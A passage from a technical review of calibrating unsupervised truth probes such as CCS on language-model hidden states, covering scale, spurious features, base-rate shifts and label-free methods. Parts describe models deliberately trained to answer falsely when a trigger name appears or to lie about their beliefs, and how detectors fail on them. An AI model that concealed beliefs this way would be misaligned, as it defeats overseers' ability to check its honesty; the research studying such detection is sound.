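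With the published settings, the balance between these two terms does not determine a sensible scale, though in principle it could. The confidence term has ten times the weight and an exponent of 0.3 instead of 2, so for any pair the combined loss falls steadily as the score moves from 0.5 towards either end, as it does in CCS. The network's last layer also limits its outputs to between −1 and 1, so the softmax output cannot exceed 0.88, and Glia rescales the range to run from 0 to 1. The paper calls this rescaling arbitrary and notes that it does not affect the predictions, but it does change the confidence scores, turning an output of 0.88 into 1.

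Glia then trains nine probes and keeps the one with the largest value of

$$\sum_i \left|\,p(x_i^+) - 0.5\,\right|$$

CCS instead keeps the probe with the lowest loss. CUAD is a set of questions about clauses in legal contracts. On this dataset, using nine probes instead of one raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 70.4 to 80.1 with Llama-3-8B, but only from 93.1 to 93.4 with Mistral-7B. Keeping the most confident probe also worked better than letting the nine vote.

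This seems to conflict with the UnifiedQA case, where the more confident probe was right only half the time. But that case compared hidden states from different parts of the model, while Glia compares probes of the same design on the same hidden states. Within such a group, high confidence may show that training succeeded, which would make it useful for choosing a probe, but it does not make the probe's scores accurate. If nine probes are equally good and differ only in scale, this rule picks the one with the most extreme scores, which makes overconfidence more likely. The paper reports F1 scores but no measure of calibration, so the size of this effect is unknown.

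Glia also sets the orientation without labelled examples. Before the main training, it briefly trains the probe on the hidden states of the answer words, with "negative" as 0 and "positive" as 1. This worked on film and product reviews for every model tested. On the harder legal datasets, the prompts contained six labelled examples, which Glia also used to set the orientation. But on Learned Hands, a set of legal problems that people had posted online, the F1 score with Llama-3-8B was still only 51.2, compared with 78.3 when the test labels were used to choose the orientation.

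### What unlabelled data cannot show

All these methods are limited because questions with identical hidden states can have different right answers. Let $q(z)$ be the share of questions with probe output $z$ whose answer is "Yes". Calibrating the probe means finding $q$, but unlabelled outputs are compatible with any $q$ that has values between 0 and 1. Knowing that half of the answers are "Yes" fixes the average of $q$ but not how $q$ varies with $z$. Calibration without labels therefore requires an assumption about $q$ or information from another source.

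An idealised example, not a measurement, shows how much an assumption can supply. Suppose that the $z$ values of "Yes" questions follow a Gaussian distribution centred at $+m$, those of "No" questions follow one centred at $-m$, both have variance $s^2$, and half of the questions belong to each group. Dividing one density by the other gives

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid z) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2mz}{s^2}\right)$$

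This is Platt scaling with an offset of zero and a slope that depends only on $m$ and $s$. We can estimate $m$ and $s$ by fitting two Gaussians to the unlabelled outputs. The table shows the result for $m = 1$.

| $s$ | Accuracy of the probe | Slope | Right score at $z = 1$ | Uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1.41 | 76% | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

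The method is weakest when the two groups overlap heavily, which is also when a user needs it most. At $s = 2$, their combined histogram looks like a single Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis, the usual measure of how its shape differs from a Gaussian, is −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.15 for 1,000 questions. Estimating the slope even roughly would take more than 10,000 questions. At $s = 1$, the excess kurtosis is −0.5, which 1,000 questions are enough to detect.

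Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, developed a method of this kind for linear classifiers in general. They fit two Gaussians to a classifier's unlabelled outputs and calculate its expected loss from the fit. They prove that the estimate converges to the true loss as the amount of data grows, provided that the Gaussian assumption holds, the user knows how common each class is, and the classes are not equally common. If the classes are equally common, swapping the two Gaussians leaves the fit unchanged, so the fit cannot show which one is "Yes". It is enough to know which class is more common, but the datasets in CCS research are typically balanced, so neither class is. Compound statements or a few labels would then be needed to identify the "Yes" Gaussian.

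The argument for the Gaussian assumption is that a linear classifier adds up many inputs, and sums of many weakly dependent quantities tend to be Gaussian. Histograms for word counts, handwritten digits and faces supported it. A CCS probe also adds up hundreds or thousands of hidden-state entries, but these can depend strongly on one another. Even a perfect fit would not show that the two groups are the true and false answers. If a probe separates long reviews from short ones, its outputs can form two Gaussians that fit just as well, and the formula will turn them into confident scores.

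*Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation (2021)* reviews several ways to estimate the error rates of a group of classifiers without labels. Some require knowing how common each class is, and one assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. The mildest assumption is only that more than half of the classifiers have an error rate below 50%. CCS probes trained on the same hidden states fit these conditions poorly, because they often find nearly the same direction and so make the same mistakes, and because each probe has an even chance of coming out reversed.

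A few labels can also supplement an assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration (2012)* models a classifier's scores as a mixture of two standard distributions and uses labels for only a fraction of the items. For CCS, a small labelled sample could determine the orientation and show whether the slope estimated from the unlabelled outputs is plausible.

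### Using a base model as the reference

One can also take calibration from a source that already has it, instead of assuming a shape for the scores. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the answers that language models write, without a truth probe. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This further training tends to make models overconfident. Tan and colleagues found that the base versions of three models were much better calibrated than the further-trained versions on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

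Their simpler method gives the base model a question and the post-trained model's answer, then uses the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence score. The second method avoids running the base model each time. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last hidden states to those of the base model, then passes the mapped states through the base model's output layer. Training the map requires questions and generated answers, but no correctness labels.

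The table gives the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is for temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's probabilities with a single number fitted on labels.

| Dataset | Model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Learned map | Temperature scaling (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
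| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the method nearly matched the correction that uses labels. On the other three datasets, it removed about half of the error and left gaps of 19 to 31 points. The base model is evidently a good reference for only some kinds of question, and a user without labels cannot tell which kind they have. Larger models did better. On TriviaQA, the ECE from the base model's probabilities was 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

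Tan and colleagues leave open why base models are well calibrated, but the training objective is a plausible reason. Base models learn by minimizing log loss on the next token in the text, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily and needs no labels beyond the text itself. However, this calibrates next-token probabilities, and the average probability of an answer's tokens also depends on its wording. A correct answer with unusual phrasing can therefore get a low score.

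DACA, an earlier method that Tan and colleagues compare with their own, fits a temperature so that a post-trained model's probabilities match those of its base model, using only questions on which both models choose the same answer. One could fit the slope of a CCS probe to a base model's probabilities in the same way, which would supply the scale that the CCS loss does not determine. There seems to be no published test of this. The method would also require access to the base model, which many developers of closed models do not provide.

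## When the probe tracks a feature other than truth

Setting the scale of a CCS probe is useful only if its direction is related to truth. A great many features in a language model can share the consistency properties that CCS looks for, although Burns and colleagues built the method on the idea that few features other than truth were likely to. A probe that has found one of these other features can have a low training loss and extreme scores while being right only half the time.

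### How other features satisfy the loss

Suppose the two texts in each pair contain the same film review, but one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Let $a$ be +1 for the "positive" text and −1 for the "negative" one, and let $s$ be +1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is not. A text is true when its ending matches the review, so the product $as$ is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Within a pair, $s$ stays the same and $a$ changes sign, so $as$ also changes sign.

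The same argument holds whatever $s$ stands for. Let $w$ be +1 if the review names an actor and −1 if it doesn't. The product $aw$ also flips sign within every pair. Before training, CCS subtracts the group means, which removes $a$ but not $aw$. For example, if half of the reviews name an actor, $aw$ already averages zero in both groups, so the subtraction doesn't change it. If the hidden states contain a direction for $aw$, a probe along that direction classifies every review that names an actor as positive, and its loss can be as low as that of a probe for truth.

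In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove a general version. Choose any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and let the probe return $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h(q_i)$ for the "No" text. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - \left(1-(1-h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

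and the raw score is exactly $h(q_i)$.

The proof lets the probe be any function of the texts and lets it output exactly 0 and 1. A real CCS probe is linear in the hidden states and its sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it can only approximate a rule, and only if some direction in the hidden states separates the texts by that rule. Farquhar and colleagues are clear that the theorem shows only that the loss does not single out truth, and that training could still find a probe that tracks it. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model, and they see no robust argument that any of these favours truth.

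Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make a similar point in terms of probability. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr\left(x \wedge P(x)\right) + \Pr\left(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)\right) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test as well as "true" does. Checking the other axioms of probability would rule out some properties, they argue, but nowhere near enough to leave only truth.

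### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training goes wrong in practice by adding features to the prompts. They used IMDB reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained probes from 50 random starting points. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. The probes predicted sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them, and a substantial number of the CCS probes identified the inserted word 100% of the time. The principal component of the displacements and k-means clustering also followed the inserted word, so the CCS loss alone does not explain the failure.

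Few real datasets have questions that end in "Banana", so the next test used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues chose her verdict on each review at random and added it after the review. The probes again predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. For Chinchilla and T5, this happened when the prompt stated her opinion only once. An instruction-tuned version of T5 was more robust, and the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

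The inserted words at least split the CCS probes on Chinchilla into groups, depending on each probe's starting point. Alice's opinion caused no such split, so a user who compared several training runs would have found that they agreed.

It is less clear what these probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by comparing the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence with the one at the end of the text, without representing anyone's opinion. The prompt is also a little unfair, because if everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" may accurately report the speaker's view whenever Alice says "positive", whatever the review says. Either way, the confidence score is not useful to a user who wants to know about the review.

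A third test asked for the topic of a text. The prompt stated no opinion about that text, but its worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers for companies and did well on other topics. This would be the most worrying result, because matching words cannot explain it, but it is also the least well supported. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on companies, and so did the probes on the instruction-trained T5. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to replicate the finding on three other models and could not.

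### Sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann found failures without inserting anything. They ran CCS on LLaMA-30b, using pairs of simple factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached low losses, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. The table gives their results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units.

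| Layer of LLaMA-30b | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, plain sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, although subtracting the means should remove that difference. A correction in the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* partly explains this. Only the neural-network probes could still distinguish negated from non-negated statements. Once both groups have the same mean, any linear function has the same average on both, but a nonlinear function can use differences in how the groups are spread. The linear probes did not detect negation, but they also learned directions with a low loss and no correlation with truth.

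Levinstein and Herrmann plotted calibration curves for supervised probes but not for CCS, though its calibration can be estimated from the averages. The CCS probe at the fourth layer from the end, which had the lowest loss of the three, had a mean raw score of 0.989. Since no score can exceed 1, most scores must have been close to that. With 56.8% of the answers right, the Brier score would be about 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5.

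### Sentiment in a test of common sense

Schouten and Bloem found a similar problem in COPA, a standard dataset that Burns and colleagues had also used. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and the two texts in each pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". On Llama-2-7b, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% over 30 starting points, and the best run reached 68%.

Their eigenproblem method ranks directions by how nearly the two texts of a pair cancel. Its top direction did no better, at 53%. To see what that direction represented, they read the questions with the most extreme values along it. For "The smoke alarm went off", "I burnt my dinner" had a value of 3.06 and "I lit a candle" had −2.18. For "The host served dinner to his guests", "His guests went hungry" had 3.23 and "His guests were gracious" had −2.25. The direction followed the sentiment of the answers,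 with the nastier alternative scoring higher whether or not it was the plausible one. When neither was nasty, as with a car that accelerates or a car door that opens, both values were close to zero.

The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The hidden states contained information about the right answer, but the pairs differed more strongly in sentiment.

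Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the pairs contrast along its direction, so the spread of eigenvalues can indicate, without labels, that the probe may be tracking a feature other than truth. One eigenvalue stands out for Amazon reviews and two for COPA, while for the entailment dataset SNLI the contrast is spread over many directions.

The eigenvalues do not identify which direction represents truth. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading examples, and they needed labels to confirm what the second direction did. If the two directions make independent mistakes, 50 labelled questions would be enough to pick the 70% direction over the 53% one about 95% of the time. The eigenvalue check would also miss the problem if every favourable review in a dataset happened to be long, because sentiment and length would then produce a single strong contrast.

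### What calibration does to such a probe

Suppose a probe tracks a word inserted at the end of the prompt, giving "Yes" a score of 0.95 after "Banana" and 0.05 after "Shed". Each word ends half of the prompts, and "Yes" is correct for 60% of the questions in each half. Platt scaling has two parameters and only two scores to fit, so with enough labels it matches the frequency in each half exactly. Both frequencies are 0.6, so the slope is zero, the offset is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and every question gets a confidence of 0.6, the base rate.

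| Probe that follows the inserted word | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores of 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.4525 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After Platt scaling: 0.60 for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The correction has cut the Brier score by almost half and made the calibration perfect, but the user now sees "Yes, 60%" next to every question. Isotonic regression would give the same result. Such a large improvement can look like a success, so the corrected score should be compared with $q(1-q)$, the score from always predicting the base rate $q$, rather than with the uncorrected score. Here $q(1-q)$ is 0.24, and the corrected probe does not beat it.

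With few labels the slope will not be exactly zero. If, among 200 labelled questions, "Yes" happened to be right 64% of the time after "Banana" and 56% after "Shed", the corrected scores would be 0.64 and 0.56. On new questions this raises the Brier score only to 0.2416, so at worst the user gets a useless score that looks slightly informative.

A feature that correlates with truth does more damage. Suppose the probe follows Alice's opinion, half of the answers are "Yes", and in the calibration data Alice is right 90% of the time whichever answer she gives. Platt scaling then returns 0.9 when she says "Yes" and 0.1 when she says "No". These scores are calibrated and highly informative, and testing on data from the same source would confirm both. The table shows the same scores on questions where Alice is right less often.

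| How often Alice is right | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (calibration data) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Once Alice is right less than 70% of the time, a constant 0.5 would have a better Brier score. The scores alone don't show the change, because the probe is as confident as before. But a few labels from the new questions would show it. If the scores of 0.9 were still calibrated, the chance of only ten right answers out of 20 would be less than one in 100,000.

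Supervised probes can fail in the same way, because labels only rule out features that disagree with truth somewhere in the training data. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains that so many features remain possible because training requires well-settled, unambiguous facts, on which many properties coincide with truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on plain statements about other subjects and tested them on scientific facts. The last-layer probe was 82.6% accurate on plain facts but only 40.8% accurate on negated ones, so a score calibrated on the plain facts would have overstated the probe's accuracy on the negated facts by about 42 points. Adding the plain facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer. *Truth is Universal*, a later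 paper that addresses this failure, reports better results, with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the unwanted features before training. They average the two hidden states of each pair, which cancels whatever flips within the pair, including truth, and keeps what the two texts share, such as a final "Banana". They sort these averages into clusters, then normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. In a cluster where every prompt ends in "Banana", $w$ is always +1, so $aw$ equals $a$. Subtracting the means removes it but keeps truth, which still varies within the cluster.

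When the random-word test was repeated on Mistral-7B with 50 training runs, cluster normalisation raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, and that of the principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. The gains from normalisation are large, but the feature in this test divides the data into clean clusters.

The method should work less well when the feature correlates with truth. If Alice is right 90% of the time when she says "positive", then 90% of the "positive" texts in those pairs are true, so subtracting their mean also removes most of the truth signal. The variance of $as$ falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

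### Building better pairs

Another approach is to write pairs that differ only in truth. For COPA, this would mean choosing alternatives with similar sentiment, which is easy once somebody has noticed the problem. However, people can only balance the features they think of.

The wording around the pairs also affects accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy with Chinchilla when the prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally. They had no principled reason to prefer that prompt, and the improvement was less consistent on other models. A user without labels could not have known which prompt to choose.

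### Models trained to give false answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to test for the problem, but not to remove it. The researchers trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Since the researchers know both the truth and the false rule, they can see which a probe follows. They built 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

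In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Bob's answers has an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts has an average of 0.87. They report how much of this gap each probe closes. The last column below converts their averages back into AUROC.

| Probe, tested on Bob's hard questions | Share of gap closed | Approximate AUROC |
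|---|---|---|
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |

CCS probes rarely switched to Bob's answers in this test. Their ranking performance on Alice's easy questions was also a good predictor of their performance on Bob's hard ones, which helps a user who can check only the easy questions. However, they often ranked Alice's questions poorly, and supervised probes did better overall.

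Training on all the questions removed most of the benefit, even though being able to include questions that nobody can answer should be a strength of a method without labels. One possible reason is that the mixed data contain more contrasts for the probe to choose from, including Bob's rule. Varying the prompts' wording did similar harm. On Mistral-7B, the share of the gap that CCS closed fell from 67% to −1% when the prompts used a mixture of templates, and recovered to 52% when every prompt ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?" For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the mixture reduced the share only from 87% to 83%.

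Mallen and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the CCS scores, but only to decide which end of the scale meant "true", and they report no measure of calibration. Their models' errors also follow simple rules that the experimenters chose. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a harder test with 13 models trained to say things they do not believe, and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there.

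## New datasets, unequal base rates and unanswerable questions

People who cannot label their own questions may still have labelled questions from elsewhere. Tao and colleagues intended Platt scaling for this situation, where a user would fit a CCS probe and its correction on a dataset with known answers, then apply both to a dataset without labels. They tested this in both directions between the IMDB film reviews and the BoolQ reading questions.

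| Trained and corrected on | Tested on | Uncorrected accuracy | Uncorrected Brier | Accuracy with Platt | Brier with Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | BoolQ | 65.8% | 0.2592 | 68.6% | 0.1980 |
| IMDB | BoolQ | 71.0% | 0.1951 | 71.2% | 0.1938 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 86.1% | 0.1070 | 87.3% | 0.0892 |
| BoolQ | IMDB | 86.7% | 0.1130 | 71.5% | 0.1922 |

The probe's direction transferred well. A probe trained on film reviews answered BoolQ questions better than one trained on BoolQ itself, and its uncorrected Brier score was slightly better than the BoolQ probe's score after correction with BoolQ labels. The prompts could explain some of this, since Tao and colleagues do not say how many wordings the transfer test covered. But earlier CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews showed much the same pattern, averaging 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, 0.6 points above probes trained and tested on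 the same dataset. Burns and colleagues, who reported that result, suspect that right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the hidden states on easy tasks, which makes the direction easier to find.

This would also explain the uncorrected Brier scores. If true and false texts lie far apart on IMDB, CCS can reach extreme scores there with fairly small weights, and those weights give more moderate scores on BoolQ questions. A probe trained on BoolQ needs larger weights and should be more overconfident on IMDB reviews. Its Brier score on IMDB was a little worse than the IMDB probe's, although its accuracy was a little higher.

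The correction did not transfer. The IMDB curve barely changed the results on BoolQ, and the BoolQ curve raised the Brier score on IMDB by 70%. Underconfidence accounts for part of that increase. A curve fitted to a probe that is right 69% of the time should return confidences averaging about 0.69. If every IMDB answer got that confidence and none of the answers changed, the Brier score would be about 0.147. The rest of the increase must come from the answers that changed, which lowered accuracy by 15 points.

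A Platt curve with a positive slope changes answers only by moving the threshold, and 15 points is a large drop in accuracy for a threshold shift to cause if most scores are near 0 or 1. Negative slopes could also explain the drop. On a prompt where the BoolQ probe did little better than chance, noise could make the fitted slope negative, which would reverse the answers of a probe that worked well on reviews. If this happened on two prompts out of ten, accuracy would be $0.8 \times 0.867 + 0.2 \times 0.133 = 0.72$, close to the published 0.715. As with the isotonic result on IMDB, printing the fitted slopes would show whether this explanation is right.

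Tao and colleagues suggest that sentiment may be a more general task than question answering, or that Platt scaling overfitted. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely with two parameters and at least 500 labels. They conclude that calibration may depend more on the task than on the language model, but they used only one language model, so they could not compare the two effects. The two datasets also differ in difficulty, answer words and text length, and any of these could be the cause. They could have kept the task fixed by measuring transfer between IMDB and the Yelp reviews from their first test.

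Shi and colleagues fitted one correction to several datasets and still found errors within single datasets, which supports the idea that calibration depends on the dataset. But UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder were miscalibrated in opposite directions on the same BoolQ questions, so the task alone does not determine calibration.

### How subtracting the means depends on the base rate

Before CCS can score a new dataset, it has to subtract the mean hidden state of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's hidden state, and do the same for the "No" texts. In their transfer tests, Burns and colleagues computed these means separately for each dataset. Importantly, they had also balanced the labels in every dataset.

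Consider the difference between the two hidden states of a pair, measured along the probe's direction. Let $c$ be the part due to the words "Yes" and "No", which is the same for every pair. Suppose that truth adds $+d$ if "Yes" is the right answer and $-d$ if "No" is. If a share $q$ of the answers is "Yes", the average difference is

$$c + qd - (1-q)d = c + (2q-1)d$$

Subtracting the means removes this whole amount and leaves

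$$\text{"Yes" questions: } d - (2q-1)d = 2(1-q)d, \qquad \text{"No" questions: } -d - (2q-1)d = -2qd$$

In a balanced dataset these are $d$ and $-d$, as intended. At $q = 0.9$ they are $0.2d$ and $-1.8d$. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the "Yes" questions now lie very close to zero, where the probe switches from one answer to the other. The offset $b$ cannot correct this, because it is added to both texts of a pair and so does not change which one scores higher.

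The effect on accuracy depends on how much the differences vary for other reasons. The table assumes this variation is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $d$.

| Share of "Yes" answers | "Yes" questions answered correctly | "No" questions answered correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 70% | 73% | 92% | 78% |
| 90% | 58% | 96% | 62% |
| 99% | 51% | 98% | 51% |

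Contrast-consistent search subtracts the mean activation from the "Yes" and "No" versions of the questions separately, which makes the probe answer "Yes" about half the time, whatever the true share is. If "Yes" were correct for 90% of the questions, always answering "Yes" would be right far more often than the probe. The subtraction does not change how the questions are ranked, so the problem would not show up in AUROC, and a few labels would be enough to correct the threshold.

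Training on unbalanced data may do more lasting harm. After the subtraction, the variance due to truth is $4q(1-q)d^2$, which is $0.36d^2$ at $q = 0.9$ and about $0.04d^2$ at $q = 0.99$. Other features keep their full variance, so CCS is more likely to pick one of them. If every answer is "Yes", truth contributes nothing to the variance in this simple model.

A user could instead keep the means from a balanced dataset. This works if the new questions use the same prompt, but a different prompt or different answer words will change $c$. The new dataset's mean gives only the sum $c + (2q-1)d$, and without labels or a known base rate, the user can't separate the wording term $c$ from the truth term $(2q-1)d$.

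### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A change in base rates can also miscalibrate a score that was perfectly calibrated on other data. Suppose a calibration set contains 500 "Yes" questions and 500 "No" questions, and 200 of the "Yes" questions and 50 of the "No" questions get a score of 0.8. The score is calibrated, because 200 out of 250 is 80%. Now take 1,000 new questions of the same kinds, of which only 100 have the answer "Yes". The same score goes to 40 "Yes" questions and 90 "No" questions, so only 31% of the questions that get it have the answer "Yes".

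The general correction follows from Bayes' rule, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave a procedure for it in 2002. Let $\pi$ be the old base rate, $\pi'$ the new one, and $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ the densities of the score among "Yes" and "No" questions. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s)}{P(\text{No} \mid s)} = \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

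Only the last term contains the base rate. Correcting the score $p$ therefore means replacing that term:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}$$

A score of 0.8 fitted at a base rate of 50% has log-odds of 1.39. Moving to a base rate of 10% adds −2.20, which gives log-odds of −0.81, or a probability of 0.31.

| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Corrected for 10% | Corrected for 1% |
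|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The correction is valid only under label shift, which means that $f_1$ and $f_0$, the distributions of scores within each class, stay the same. Label shift is plausible if the new dataset has the same kinds of questions in different proportions, but not if its questions are harder. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC on the new data rules it out. IMDB and BoolQ would probably fail this test, since the IMDB probe was much less accurate on BoolQ.

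The scores also have to be calibrated before the correction. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the log-odds is the same size under both base rates, but the resulting error in probability may be larger or smaller. If a probe gives 0.9 where 0.8 would be right, correcting for a 10% base rate turns these into 0.50 and 0.31, so the error grows from 10 points to 19.

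If the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled scores. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the steps:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every score for the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

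*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that this procedure needs a fully calibrated classifier that is also reasonably accurate. For example, suppose a probe gives only two scores and is right 80% of the time in each class, while the true base rate of the new data is 10%. If the two scores are 0.8 and 0.2, matching the probe's accuracy, the procedure converges to 10%. If the probe is overconfident and returns 0.95 and 0.05 instead, it converges to 23%. Uncorrected CCS scores are therefore a poor starting point for this procedure.

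CCS adds a further problem, because subtracting the new dataset's own means shifts the scores within each class. The label shift assumption then fails for the scores even if it holds for the questions. In the Gaussian model above, suppose a probe calibrated on balanced data is applied to questions with a 10% base rate, using the new means. Of the questions that score 0.8, only 8% have the answer "Yes", but the base-rate formula gives 31%. The formula would be right with the old means, so anyone using it should keep the means from the labelled data, along with the probe and the Platt curve.

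### A broader test of methods that use no target labels

The problems described so far could be specific to CCS or to small models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models without chat training. They argue that earlier evaluations were too favourable because the datasets had balanced answers, clear right answers and no feature more prominent than truth, so they built datasets that lack each of these properties.

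| Method | How it scores statements | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Direction that minimises the CCS loss | None |
| PCA | First principal component of the pair differences | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Supervised probe trained on comparisons of two numbers | Easy task only |
| CCS with easy-to-hard | Probe trained on a weighted sum of both losses | Easy task only |
| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or easy task only |
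| Zero-shot prompting | Model's preference for one answer word over the other | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Same, after worked examples that the model has labelled itself over several rounds | None |

Ensembles weighted their members either by agreement between members or by each member's AUROC on the easy task. Supervised probes and prompts with correct labels served as upper bounds.

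Canavan and colleagues made two choices that favour CCS and that a user without labels could not make. They chose the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and they picked the orientation of the unsupervised probes that gave the higher AUROC. They also scored each statement by the difference between its two hidden states along the probe's direction, without applying a sigmoid. Their results can therefore be used to assess the ranking and relative spread of scores, but not whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the statement is true.

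### When another feature is more prominent than truth

For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Canavan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model, and asked which was better. They then added a feature to one of the two at random. In one version, they stated in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, they gave the solution extra punctuation or a different tense. These tests used the 8-billion-parameter model.

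The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with unusual punctuation, and within 2 points with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents the professor's agreement more strongly than the other two features. They also tried the cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues, which had worked well against random words, but found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA.

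In the other tests, the competing feature was already in the data. LIAR is a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

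Results were similar on comments from news sites. Methods used to detect sexually explicit comments usually predicted toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, and no method avoided the problem on both datasets.

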